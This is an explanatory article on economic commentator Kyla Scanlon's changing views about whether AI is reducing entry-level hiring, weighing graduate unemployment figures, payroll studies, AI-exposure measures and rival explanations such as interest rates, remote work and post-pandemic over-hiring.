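# Kyla Scanlon on AI and the shrinking supply of entry-level jobs

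## Kyla Scanlon and the hiring market she writes about

Kyla Scanlon is an American economic commentator who explains money, markets and policy to a mostly young audience. She often writes about why many college graduates cannot find a first job even though unemployment in the United States is fairly low and employers are laying off few people. Gaines reported for NPR in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the unemployment rate in June 2026 was 5.7% among recent graduates and 4.1% among all workers. Many of the graduates suspect that artificial intelligence is a cause. In a ZipRecruiter survey that Gaines cites, 47% of them said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

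### Her work and how she gathers material

Scanlon studied finance, economics and data analytics at Western Kentucky University, then worked for Capital Group, an investment firm in Los Angeles. In July 2024 she told the economist Tyler Cowen that she got in only through a blind résumé and that an Ivy League degree still matters for a lot of the big finance jobs (*Kyla Scanlon on Communicating Economic Ideas through Social Media*, Conversations with Tyler, 2024). She had meant to do a doctorate after a few years in a large institution, but the pandemic upset that plan, and she began making videos about the economy instead. She has worked as a commentator since then, interpreting other people's data and adding what she hears from her audience.

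Her first book, *In This Economy? How Money and Markets Really Work* (2024), uses hand-drawn diagrams to explain the basics of how the economy works. Her website, *Making economics make sense*, lists her current work as a monthly Substack newsletter, columns for New York Times Opinion, daily short explainer videos and a monthly video with *Foreign Policy* magazine. A second book is due in autumn 2027. Penguin Random House's author page, *Kyla Scanlon*, puts her audience at more than a million people across platforms and lists her as a contributor and analyst at CNN and a research fellow at the American Institute of Boys and Men. She is also a senior fellow at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, where her role is to work on economic policy broadly, according to the group's announcement, *Sameera Fazili, Andrew Hammond, Kyla Scanlon, and Joel Thayer Join Vanderbilt*.

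Scanlon is best known for coining "vibecession," her name for a period in which the economic data look strong while the public feels that things are going badly. She first used the word in a Substack post in 2022 and then expanded on it in the New York Times (Fortune, 2024). She treats a vibecession as something that starts and stops. She dated the beginning to 2022, when sentiment and data diverged, in a comment that the blog Astral Codex Ten reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Vibecession*. By April 2025 she was saying the country was not in one, as Botros reported in *Kyla Scanlon, the Gen Z economic commentator who coined the word 'vibecession'* (2025). In September 2026 she was discussing the current state of the vibecession with the economist Jared Bernstein in The Contrarian's *The Economy Is Doing Well, Except for Most of the People* (2026).

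"Vibecession" only partly describes the graduate job market. The term means that people feel bad about the economy even though the economic data are fine. For recent graduates, some of the data are bad too, but this is hidden in averages for the whole workforce.

Scanlon draws partly on published statistics and partly on what people tell her. In the Cowen interview, she said she receives hundreds of comments a day from people describing their own circumstances, most of them aged 20 to 35, and that this is the main thing she has that other commentators on the Federal Reserve lack. Before publishing *Gen Z and the End of Predictable Progress*, her long essay of February 2025, she spent about eight months touring with her book, visiting more than 20 states and speaking at universities including Harvard, MIT, Western Kentucky and Notre Dame. Young people in Louisiana, Indiana, New York and elsewhere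 told her they were worried about finding a job now and, she wrote, "extremely worried" about whether a career as people know it would still exist in five years. Two posts from late 2025 in *Kyla's Newsletter* also draw on her travels, one about 30 days in nine cities and the other about lessons from 40 weeks of travel.

Conversations like these are decent evidence of what people fear and expect. If students in several distant states bring the same worry to the same visitor, it has spread well beyond one campus or industry. The worry has consequences even if it is wrong, because people choose degrees, employers and debts partly based on what they expect.

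The people Scanlon hears from came to listen to an economics commentator or felt strongly enough to write a comment. A graduate who found a job within two weeks has less reason to do either, so her audience is not a random sample and can't show how common the worry is. The essay gives no unemployment rate for recent graduates to check their worry against.

Talk is even weaker evidence about causes. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate whom Gaines interviewed, had sent about 450 applications since the previous September and had about 19 interviews and no offer. She thinks AI may be part of the reason. She could be right, but applicants almost never learn why they were rejected, and she would have received much the same replies if employers had frozen their budgets or given each job to somebody with five years' experience.

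Scanlon concedes a fair amount of this. She opens the essay by warning that generations are hard to generalise about, and in a footnote she calls the piece "pretty deterministic" about technology and says that policy choices, economic structures and access to opportunity matter as well. Her use of figures is uneven, though. The essay cites both a measurement, the St. Louis Fed's estimate of how little wealth the young own, and a forecast, McKinsey's figure of 375 million people who might need new skills by 2030.

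Her interviews with officials partly make up for what the road trips lack. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has twelve regional banks, whose presidents have research staff and regular contact with employers. Since September 2025 Scanlon has published conversations with Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed, partly about AI's impact on entry-level work; with Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed, about the state of the job market and how his bank tries to measure it; and with Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed and Tom Barkin of the Richmond Fed. They see far more data than a student does, but in interviews they are still giving their judgement, and informed people differ a good deal about AI and hiring.

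### What the graduate figures show

Most of the numbers in this debate come from *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, a data series that begins in 1990 and that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, updates every quarter. The New York Fed defines a recent graduate as anyone aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher. That includes people five years into a career as well as people a month out of college, so the series is an imprecise way to study first jobs. The comparison group is all workers aged 16 to 65, and the rates are seasonally adjusted three-month averages, according to the chart notes in Ember's New York Times report, *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years*.

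The local news site FingerLakes1.com reported the newest figures in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Unemployment among recent graduates fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year.

| Period | Unemployment among recent graduates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6% | *College graduate unemployment eases* |
| July to September 2025 | 5.3% | New York Fed |
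| October to December 2025 | about 5.7% | New York Fed |
| March 2026 | 5.6% | *College graduate unemployment eases* |
| June 2026 | 5.7% | Gaines |
| July to September 2026 | 5.2% | *College graduate unemployment eases* |

The recent fall looks like good news, and half a point since June is not trivial. Set against the same quarter of 2025, however, the improvement is a tenth of a point, which is small enough to be noise. The rate is still well above where it stood before the pandemic. For the whole country, unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, as SparkyData's *Most of New York City's recent unemployment gap* (2026) notes, so graduates were still roughly a point worse off. (The two figures are not from the same series, and the gap is approximate.)

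It is odd that recent graduates now have higher unemployment than the workforce as a whole. Through the 1990s and early 2000s their rate was typically lower, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out from the same New York Fed chart. A degree used to more than make up for inexperience. The blog's view that the students its author talks to have an exaggerated fear of a real shift seems about right. At an unemployment rate of 5.2%, about nineteen in twenty recent graduates in the labour force have some kind of job.

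The unemployment rate covers only people who are looking for work, so a graduate who gives up after 500 applications is no longer counted. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, the economists Fairlie and Wu (2026) also counted recent graduates who say they want a job but are not searching, which raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. Even on this wider measure, they found no statistically significant jump in the summer of 2026.

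Graduates with "some kind of job" may still be underemployed, which the New York Fed defines as working in a job that does not usually require a degree. The bank's researchers identify these jobs using a US Department of Labor survey on the education each occupation requires. The share of graduates who were underemployed reached 42.5% at the end of 2025, its highest since 2020, and was 42.5% again in the third quarter of 2026.

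*Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes the rise in underemployment over the past three years as slight, though people quote the 42.5% figure as if it described a collapse. A graduate who manages a shop may earn a reasonable wage and still count as underemployed, and some people use such jobs to gain experience before moving on. The New York Fed used to separate "good non-college jobs" from low-wage ones, but it stopped updating that split after the second quarter of 2023, so the current figure doesn't show how many of the 42.5% are in jobs that lead to better ones.

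### Few layoffs, few openings

Economists call the job market these graduates are entering "low-hire, low-fire" because employers lay off few people but also hire few. This is comfortable for people who have jobs, but the lack of openings makes it very hard for anyone else to get one, including graduates looking for their first.

In a hypothetical town, accounting firms employ 1,000 people. Each year 100 of them retire or move away, and 100 graduates look for work. Normally the firms hire all the graduates. One year the firms become cautious. They dismiss nobody but fill only half the vacancies, leaving 50 graduates without jobs. Unemployment among the town's accountants is then only 5%, but it is 50% among that year's graduates and zero among everyone else.

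If hiring returns to normal the next year, the firms will again have 100 vacancies, but 150 people will apply for them, because the 50 left over from the year before will be competing with 100 new graduates. A third of the applicants will still not get a job.

Hiring can fall even if the firms haven't decided to cut back. If the existing accountants become nervous about changing jobs and 50 leave instead of 100, firms that replace everyone who leaves will hire only 50 people.

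The real market is messier, but the data show the same pattern. According to a Fortune commentary (2026), people entering the workforce for the first time made up 13.3% of the unemployed in July 2025, a 37-year high, and 10.6% in February 2026, which is still higher than at any point in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Newcomers therefore bear an unusually large share of unemployment today, but they aren't necessarily worse off than the class of 2009. In a deep recession, millions of experienced workers also lose their jobs, which lowers newcomers' share of the unemployed even when newcomers are doing very badly.

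The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has better evidence, which Rogelberg describes in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes* (2026). Its researchers compared the share of 16-to-24-year-olds in work with the share of 25-to-64-year-olds and found that the gap has widened since 2023. They wrote that the labour market can look strong on the surface while becoming "much less hospitable to new entrants". The measure includes people who have stopped looking for work, but it also includes teenagers and students, so it is weaker evidence about graduates specifically.

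Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests why employers would neither hire nor fire. Its reporters, who say they talk to scores of chief executives a month, write that many executives feel they hired too many people during the pandemic. With the economy, tariffs, geopolitics and AI all uncertain, these executives find it easier to freeze hiring and wait. This is the same kind of evidence as Scanlon's, but from employers, and it has the same limits. It shows how employers explain themselves, but not how much each reason counts.

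### AI exposure

AI is one item on that list, and Scanlon ranks it higher than most. She sees it as half of a "double disruption" facing young people, with politics as the other half. Researchers testing whether AI belongs that high usually start with AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or help with. Software developers and marketing managers score high, while home health aides, physical therapists and construction workers score low.

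Exposure depends on a job's tasks, not on whether the employer uses AI. A junior marketing job that consists mostly of drafting copy and summarising survey results is highly exposed because a language model can do both. Its exposure is the same whether the firm has never bought an AI subscription or uses AI for all its drafting. Exposure also covers cases in which AI makes the junior employee faster and more worth hiring. A high score therefore suggests where to look for an effect, but does not show that AI has replaced anyone.

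Researchers don't all define exposure to AI the same way, so two studies of "exposed" jobs can describe rather different workers. In a February 2026 analysis that Rogelberg cites, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, grouped industries by exposure. His high-exposure group included warehousing and storage, which few people have in mind when they worry about AI's effect on graduates.

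Expectations about AI can also change hiring before AI does any of the work, an effect that no exposure score captures. Axios argues that when AI executives warn that their products will soon handle much entry-level office work, they give employers permission to pause hiring in advance. A firm might leave a junior post empty this year because its managers expect software to do the work next year.

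## How far AI explains the fall in entry-level hiring

People who say that AI is taking entry-level jobs may mean that it could do the work, that employers are hiring fewer juniors because of it, or that it is the main reason the job market is weak. Each claim needs different evidence. A law firm might own software that summarises contracts as well as a trainee does and still recruit as many trainees as before. Or it might hire two fewer because of the software, while law firms across the city cut a hundred trainee posts in total, nearly all because clients are short of money. AI would then have reduced hiring, but it would explain only 2% of the fall.

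### What Scanlon says about AI as a cause

Scanlon's most alarming line about AI is in her February 2025 essay, *Gen Z and the End of Predictable Progress*, where she wrote that AI "can eliminate entire professional categories overnight". She added that career paths that used to promise stability "might not even exist in two years". She probably meant "overnight" as rhetoric, though a student choosing a degree may have taken it literally. Both lines are about what AI could do, and she didn't write that employers were already hiring fewer juniors because of it. She did describe damage under way to careers in science and technology, but she attributed it to funding cuts and rolling layoffs at tech companies. She expected AI to create jobs as well as destroy them, and her footnote about determinism applies most of all to lines like the two quoted here.

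Scanlon was more guarded in July 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed her for *How the Attention Economy Is Devouring Gen Z*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. She mostly described young people's fear. They hear "all these stories" about AI replacing entry-level jobs, she said, and wonder where they can start if AI is "supposedly" going to do them all. When she mentioned how much work the software company Salesforce had automated, she added "so they say".

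She went further at two points. She said AI was already one reason, along with the cost of college, that a degree no longer brings a predictable return. She also said she wouldn't be surprised by "a flood rather than a slow drip" of job losses, given how much money companies were putting into AI. Spending is a poor guide to results, as she half admitted earlier in the conversation when she pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse didn't work out.

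Some of the gloomiest ideas in the interview are Klein's. He said AI might double or triple unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds within six years, and argued that it would slow hiring by making existing workers more productive. Scanlon answered that nobody seemed to have a good policy for such a case. She then gave the example of the nail industry, which was once about half a percent of the US economy and shrank while other industries grew. She said people had to hope for something similar with AI.

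Over the following months she raised the subject with the Federal Reserve officials she interviewed, beginning with Beth Hammack. In her introduction to the October interview with Austan Goolsbee, reprinted in Metals Mine's *Chicago Fed President Austan Goolsbee on What the Job Market Is Really*, she promises a discussion of "what AI is doing to early-career hiring" in a "steady-but-thin" job market. This wording presupposes an effect but doesn't indicate its size. The headline and subheading Scanlon gave her January 2026 conversation with Mary Daly and Tom Barkin mention uncertainty and comparisons with the 1970s and 1990s, but not AI. The headings are evidence of what she thought worth asking, while the four officials' answers are evidence only of their own views.

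Scanlon's fullest statement is *Is AI Going to Destroy Our Lives or Not?*, which appeared in or soon after May 2026, when students were booing graduation speakers who praised AI. She called the data on AI and jobs "mixed" and warned that people who claim to know what is happening are mostly selling something. She wrote that AI was "part of" the reason for depressed entry-level hiring, along with "other problems, including pandemic overhang". She cited one paper on firms that cut junior hiring when AI takes over junior work, and another, covering 243 million hires in four countries, that points to remote work as the likelier cause. She concluded from the two that "it's really not clear what is happening".

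In a conversation with Jessi Hempel, host of the podcast Hello Monday, Scanlon explains why AI is "not yet the job killer the headlines suggest", according to LinkedIn's undated event page, *How to Start Your Career in the AI Era with Kyla Scanlon*. The wording is the organiser's, but it fits the 2026 essay well.

Scanlon's emphasis has changed more than her view of how far AI is to blame. She has held since early 2025 that AI could do much junior work, and by mid-2026 she was also writing that it was one reason employers hired fewer juniors. She does not call it the main cause of the weak market in any of these pieces.

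In 2025 Scanlon wrote of whole professions disappearing, but in 2026 she adopted a more careful account from the economist Alex Imas, who treats a job as a bundle of tasks. If AI can do one of a job's two tasks, the employer will find it hard to justify keeping the worker, but if it can do one of seven, the worker has more time for the other six and may become more valuable. Scanlon's own list of jobs at risk includes customer service, back-office document processing and entry-level analyst work.

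This is an improvement, because it gives some idea of which jobs to worry about. But it is imprecise, because the number of tasks in a job depends on how finely one divides the work. Scanlon repeats Imas's example of a long-haul truck driver, whose job is in theory the single task of getting from A to B. A few paragraphs later she points out that a doorman does much more than open doors, and the same could be said of a truck driver and driving.

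### Being able to do the work

There is little doubt that AI can do a good share of what juniors do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cites a test from that year in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. The systems of late 2026 are considerably better. The economists suggest that juniors are more exposed than their seniors because AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind people write down and colleges teach. Experienced staff rely more on tacit knowledge, which they pick up on the job.

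But employers also have to find AI worth the money, and Scanlon argues that it isn't yet cheaper than labour. She cites Uber's chief technology officer, who said in April 2026 that AI costs had exceeded his budget, and a finding that more than 70% of companies overspent their AI budgets in 2025. This evidence is weaker than she suggests, because a company may overspend when staff find AI useful and use it more than planned. The overspend alone doesn't show that a junior would have done the same work for less. She also mentions Nvidia's claim that its new chip let leading providers cut the cost of running AI models tenfold, so if high prices are protecting junior jobs, they may not do so for long.

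Her point about adoption is better. Citing the economist Guy Berger, she writes that only about one US firm in five uses AI. That limits how many junior jobs AI can have replaced directly, but only loosely, because a few large firms employ a lot of people. The adoption figure also leaves out firms that stop hiring because they expect to use AI later.

### What the payroll records show

The best evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. In an August 2026 update of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared how employment changed for workers of different ages in each group.

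They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI also grew, by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in the other three.

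The 19% measures how far employment of young people in exposed jobs fell behind that in less exposed ones. Suppose each group had 100 young people in November 2022. By June 2026, the less exposed group had grown to 110, while the exposed group had shrunk to about 89. That is an 11% fall, but it leaves the exposed group 21 short of the 110 it would have reached had it kept pace, which is a gap of 19%. Roughly half of that gap comes from lost jobs, and the rest from growth that didn't happen.

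Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and little comes from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay has hardly adjusted. The gap is also growing. It was 15% by the same measure in July 2025, the month of Scanlon's interview with Klein.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. This is weaker evidence for AI's role than it seems, because any hiring freeze falls mainly on newcomers. A slump in demand for software might be expected to hurt developers of 45 as well as those of 23, but if employers in office-based industries had frozen hiring because they were overstaffed, the records would show much the same difference between young and old.

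The difference between kinds of exposed job is harder to explain without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use its AI model Claude to separate occupations in which AI mostly does tasks outright from those in which it mostly helps a person do them. The declines are concentrated where AI does the tasks, while employment is flat or rising where it helps, especially for experienced workers. Overstaffing or expensive borrowing would not obviously produce that split. The gap for young workers also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

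The researchers acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require. This might reflect a wider problem with graduate jobs, or AI might be hurting those jobs in particular because it is best at handling the knowledge taught in college. Some of the divergence between jobs more and less exposed to AI started before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They call their findings descriptive and caution that these do not estimate AI's causal effect.

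The gap is also wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Among 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample, employment fell by 11% in exposed jobs and rose by 10% in other jobs. Their total employment fell by about 2%, which means a little over half of them started in exposed jobs. By a rough calculation, if 40% had started there, the same two trends would have produced a small rise in young people's employment.

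Employers' own accounts agree with the payroll records but are less reliable. *Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) describes a survey of 600 recruiters in which one in three employers said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI. A July 2026 brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that human resources executives see AI's effect mainly in merged roles and in posts that firms avoid filling. The brief also describes scepticism among economists and industry leaders about companies that blame layoffs on AI. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 has an obvious reason to blame AI for layoffs instead of that decision.

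The job cuts in such stories can also be small. In one of Scanlon's examples, Bank of America's chief executive said in 2026 that the bank had shed 1,000 jobs by "eliminating work and applying technology". That was roughly half a percent of its workforce of about 210,000, and Scanlon doesn't indicate how many of the lost jobs were junior ones.

### A gap that opened before ChatGPT

Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, objects that the timing doesn't fit AI as the cause. According to Rogelberg (2026), he dates the gap between graduates' unemployment and everyone else's to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. He instead blames the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, trade uncertainty and slower immigration. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, and higher rates make firms cautious about expanding because borrowing costs more. OpenAI didn't sell a business version of ChatGPT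 until August 2023, and few large companies would have changed their recruitment because of a new, unreliable chatbot.

Slok is right that generative AI can't have opened a gap in April 2022, but it could have kept the gap open or widened it later. He is also measuring something different from the payroll study, which compares occupations with each other and doesn't look at unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, and that young workers in those occupations then fell below it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that interest rates affect overall employment but argue that they don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately in exposed occupations. In their August update, they add that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.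 This is a fairly strong reply, though rates can still be high enough to discourage hiring after they peak.

The job market has also weakened for young people outside graduate work, which is stronger evidence against AI as the main cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen for young people without degrees as well. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) returns to its researchers' earlier work on summer hiring of teenagers, chosen because AI hardly affects those jobs, where hiring had also slowed. A general slowdown must explain a good part of young people's difficulty finding work.

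A general slowdown probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Scanlon also cites Berger's observation that graduates usually fare better in a weakening job market than they are faring now. Some jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service, often don't require a degree, so AI may account for a little of the rise in unemployment among non-graduates. The payroll comparison should largely cancel out the effect of a general slowdown, because a slowdown also affects young people in less exposed jobs.

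However, if hiring is slow even where AI is irrelevant, it is odd that young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10% in the ADP sample. The choice of firms may explain the discrepancy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only firms that appear in the data throughout, and these have grown faster than firms in general.

SIEPR also reports that unemployment has risen no faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere. That counts against large-scale replacement of experienced workers, but it is much weaker evidence about first jobs, because US statistics classify unemployed people by the last job they held. A graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation, and the unemployment rate for accountants, for example, excludes anyone looking for a first accounting job.

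### Firms that buy AI

The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum told Gaines that if AI were replacing entry-level jobs, companies that rely heavily on it should be hiring fewer people. He pointed to a study by the financial software firm Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which covered more than 21,000 US companies from early 2021 to early 2026. At the companies that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in two years.

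The obvious reply is that growing firms may buy more AI. Suppose a consultancy wins a large contract, so it hires 12 more juniors and buys AI subscriptions for the whole office. The contract caused both, and without the AI the firm might have needed 20 juniors. Its AI spending and junior employment would rise together, even though AI had reduced how many juniors it hired.

By contrast, in a Harvard working paper covering 62 million workers, junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI, Axios reports. Both results can be true because one is about the number of juniors employed and the other is about new hires, and employment can rise while hiring falls if few people leave. Take a firm with 100 juniors that normally loses 30 a year and hires 35. If juniors become nervous about moving, it might lose only 15 and hire 27. It then employs 112 juniors, a rise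 of 12%, but applicants would notice only that its hiring has fallen by almost a quarter.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list further problems with this way of comparing firms. Researchers measure AI use badly, and some firms change their hiring in anticipation of adopting AI. A firm that uses AI well may also take customers from competitors, in which case the junior jobs are lost at the competitors. The Ramp and Revelio result is good evidence against the crude idea that companies buy AI and then cut their junior staff, but it can't show how many juniors those companies would have hired without AI.

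### Remote work, over-hiring and the cost of AI itself

Remote work is the rival explanation Scanlon takes most seriously. When a team works from home, she writes, it costs more to supervise and train a junior. The economist David Deming made a similar argument to Gaines and added that remote work also makes senior people more attractive, because a firm can recruit them from anywhere in the country. This would particularly hurt young people in office jobs, which are often the jobs most exposed to AI, so the two causes are hard to separate. The study of 243 million hires supports the remote-work explanation, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap they measured persists when they control for remote work. The question is unresolved, and Scanlon was right to report the disagreement.

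Over-hiring after the pandemic is a good explanation for the early part of the fall, since firms that recruited too many people in 2021 had good reason to stop in 2022. It is less convincing for 2026, because retirements and resignations should have removed most of the surplus by now, although low turnover will have slowed that down. The largest US tariff increases came in 2025, so trade uncertainty can help to explain why hiring stayed weak, but not why graduates fell behind in 2022.

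The expense of AI can also lead firms to cut jobs. Some companies that announce layoffs seem to want the cash for AI investment, according to SIEPR, and Scanlon mentions reports of firms dismissing employees to cover their AI bills. A firm that leaves ten junior posts empty to pay for computing has hired fewer people because of AI, even if AI does none of the work those people would have done. Exposure scores would not capture this effect, since the firm might make the cut in any department.

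The effect could also come later. Klein told Scanlon in 2025 that he expected companies to make their big switch to AI during the next downturn, when they would need to cut labour costs. In her 2026 essay she quoted the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who thinks AI's disruption of the labour market may not become noticeable until the next recession. Alternatively, he thinks the worst effects may stay within particular occupations, some of which may eventually look better for the people still in them. He has studied travel agents, whose numbers have fallen by more than 60% since the dotcom peak. Those who remain earn about 99% of the average private-sector wage, up from 87% in 2000.

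## The first job as training, and job search as a lottery

People who talk about a "broken career ladder" may mean that employers offer too few junior jobs, or that the search process no longer matches applicants to the jobs that exist. An accounting firm that stops taking trainees adds to the shortage of jobs. If it still wants ten trainees but can't tell which of its 4,000 applicants would be good, the problem is the search. A rejected applicant would notice little difference, but more junior jobs would fix the shortage, while fixing the search would take a better way of filling those jobs.

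Both problems seem to be present. On Handshake, a job platform for college students, employers posted 15% fewer entry-level jobs and internships in 2025 than in 2024, while applications per posting rose 26%, according to Ohio State University (2026). The drop in postings accounts for most of the crowding. If students had sent as many applications as the year before, 15% fewer postings would have meant about 18% more applications for each. The rest comes from a rise of about 7% in total applications. This is a rough guide, since some employers may have advertised elsewhere.

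### Why firms might train too few people

The argument that fewer junior jobs will damage later careers goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1962 that people learn only by trying to solve problems. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) apply his idea to AI in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*. Bove (2026), in *A Nobel economist figured out 60 years ago that people learn best*, quotes their description of entry-level tasks as "the curriculum through which workers accumulate the human capital" (skills and experience) they need later. A junior analyst who checks 200 sets of company accounts does work her employer can sell and also learns what suspicious accounts look like.

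AI can make it cheaper to get the accounts checked without her. Suppose she costs the firm $70,000 a year, including supervision, and does $70,000 worth of work, so training her costs nothing. If software can then do the same work for $20,000 a year, employing her costs $50,000 a year more than using the software, or $100,000 over two years. Suppose also that, once trained, she will be worth $150,000 more to an employer than it has to pay her. A firm that was sure of keeping her would still train her. But if there is an even chance that she will leave for a rival, the firm's expected gain is only $75,000, so it buys the software.

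The rival would have gained if she had left, so training her was worthwhile for the industry even though it wasn't for the firm. If every firm makes the same calculation, they will all be short of experienced people later. Afrouzi and colleagues model this by assuming that skills are useful across an industry, so firms ignore part of the value of learning when they decide what to automate.

A firm could protect itself by paying trainees less, but few graduates could live on $20,000 a year. A shortage of senior workers would push up their pay and might persuade firms to start training again, although the new trainees would need years to catch up. Firms are probably less likely than usual to lose trainees now, because workers are changing jobs less. Poaching is therefore more of a long-run concern than an explanation for weak hiring in 2026.

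Scanlon states only part of this argument. She says AI can do much junior work and that some firms hire fewer juniors as a result. Her point about the cost of training juniors remotely shows that she also regards a first job as training. In February 2025, she attributed a similar loss of training to Covid, writing that people her age, who started work during the pandemic, might have "severe workplace interaction gaps" because they missed formative time. The points about rivals poaching trainees and a later shortage of seniors come from economists, and she doesn't make them in these pieces.

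Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, warns that companies that automate routine work too quickly will hurt themselves by losing the "apprenticeship ladder" and the young staff who are keenest on using AI (Fore, 2026, *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire*). But a company that can hire senior staff trained elsewhere does itself little harm by cutting juniors, which is why the problem is hard to solve. In the Atlanta Fed paper, the loss from low learning "falls almost entirely on workers".

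Some large employers say they are still recruiting juniors. IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring, and Salesforce announced 1,000 places for new graduates and interns. Both companies sell AI and have an interest in showing that employers who use it still need young people, but their announcements are some evidence that not every firm will cut entry-level hiring.

### Junior jobs that change

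Erik Hurst, who co-wrote the Atlanta Fed paper, is more hopeful than the paper's warning suggests. In the Richmond Fed's *Artificial Intelligence and the Entry-Level Worker* (2026), he points out that junior lawyers do research for senior partners but also learn to work with clients and appear before judges. If AI takes over the research, they can spend more time with clients and in court.

His model allows for this because people learn from the tasks left to them. Suppose an industry has 100 kinds of task, of which software does 40 and people do 60. Better AI then takes over another 20, leaving people with 40. If it also lets the industry add 10 new kinds of task that need people, people do 50 and learn less than before. If the industry adds 30, people do 70 and learn more.

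In the model, the effect of new tasks outweighs that of automation while AI is moderately productive, but this reverses once AI is very productive. Hurst expects the supply of skilled people to hold up over the medium run and thinks a world in which machines do everything is far off. That timing is his own forecast about AI, since the model has no date for the turning point. His example also assumes that juniors can learn one half of the job without the other, but a lawyer who has never done the research may be less effective in front of a judge.

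In the model, the best policy taxes profits from automation and subsidizes creating and maintaining tasks that people can learn from. But in the August interview, Hurst advised against taxing AI while nobody knows whether it will mostly help workers or replace them.

The consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job adverts and found that junior openings requiring skills once expected of experienced staff, such as leadership and strategic decision-making, have grown by 35% since 2019. Traditional junior openings have fallen by 10%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization.’* In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the skills newly appearing in entry-level adverts were of this senior kind, compared with 7% in the least exposed.

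We can't tell from the two growth rates alone whether junior openings rose or fell overall, because that also depends on how many of each kind there were in 2019. If 1,000 openings had been split equally between the two kinds, there would now be 1,125. If only 100 of them had asked for senior skills, there would now be 945. Dan Priest, PwC's chief AI officer in the US, says the total has grown, from 7.3 million early-career adverts in 2018 to about 11 million in 2025. Those figures are worldwide, so there could still be a shortage in the United States.

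Priest also acknowledges that adverts show only what employers ask for. Many employers ask for more than they require, and a firm that asks for "leadership" from a 22-year-old may accept someone who ran a student society. PwC advises companies on reorganising work around AI, so it stands to gain if they believe jobs need redesigning.

Even so, PwC's figures are a fair objection to the claim that junior jobs are vanishing, though they offer less reassurance about training. A job that requires good judgement on the first day doesn't much help someone who hoped to develop that judgement there, and employers could keep advertising plenty of "junior" posts while training fewer beginners.

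### Job hunting as a lottery

In her July 2025 essay "Zero-Sum Thinking and the Labor Market", Scanlon compares job hunting to a lottery in which people buy as many tickets as possible. She writes that this is "destroying our belief in meritocracy itself" (quoted in Pendleton, 2025, *Kyla Scanlon on Alex Tabarrok on Sputnik*). She argues that if getting a job feels like luck, people stop believing that hard work is rewarded and conclude that the system is unjust. In her view, this encourages zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person can gain only if another loses.

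Scanlon draws partly on her own experience, in extracts that Rosano (2025) reproduces. In 2019 she applied to more than 150 jobs and most employers rejected her, although she was valedictorian, had three majors and had worked three jobs for most of her time at university. She thinks a computer would have rejected her instantly, but that depends on which criteria the employer sets. A blind résumé process got her in by hiding her university, and software can do that too.

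Her story also suggests that mass applications are older than generative AI. She was a strong candidate, but she needed 150 applications when graduate unemployment was low, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. AI may well have made the problem worse.

Scanlon argues that job sites have replaced "meaningful friction with meaningless volume", so that more applications make the typical result worse for everyone. To see how far this is true, suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, there are 500 openings, each person can take only one job, and employers fill every opening.

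| | 20 applications each | 200 applications each |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per opening | 40 | 400 |
| Chance that one application succeeds | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Total rejections or silences | 19,500 | 199,500 |
| People hired | 500 | 500 |

If employers rank applicants the same way each time, they hire the same 500 people. Job search can therefore feel ten times worse even if no jobs disappear. Even the people who succeed get far more rejections first, and everyone spends more time applying.

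If employers choose more or less at random, someone who sends 200 applications while everyone else sends 20 is almost certain to get a job. Once everyone sends 200, the advantage disappears, but anyone who goes back to 20 will do much worse than the rest.

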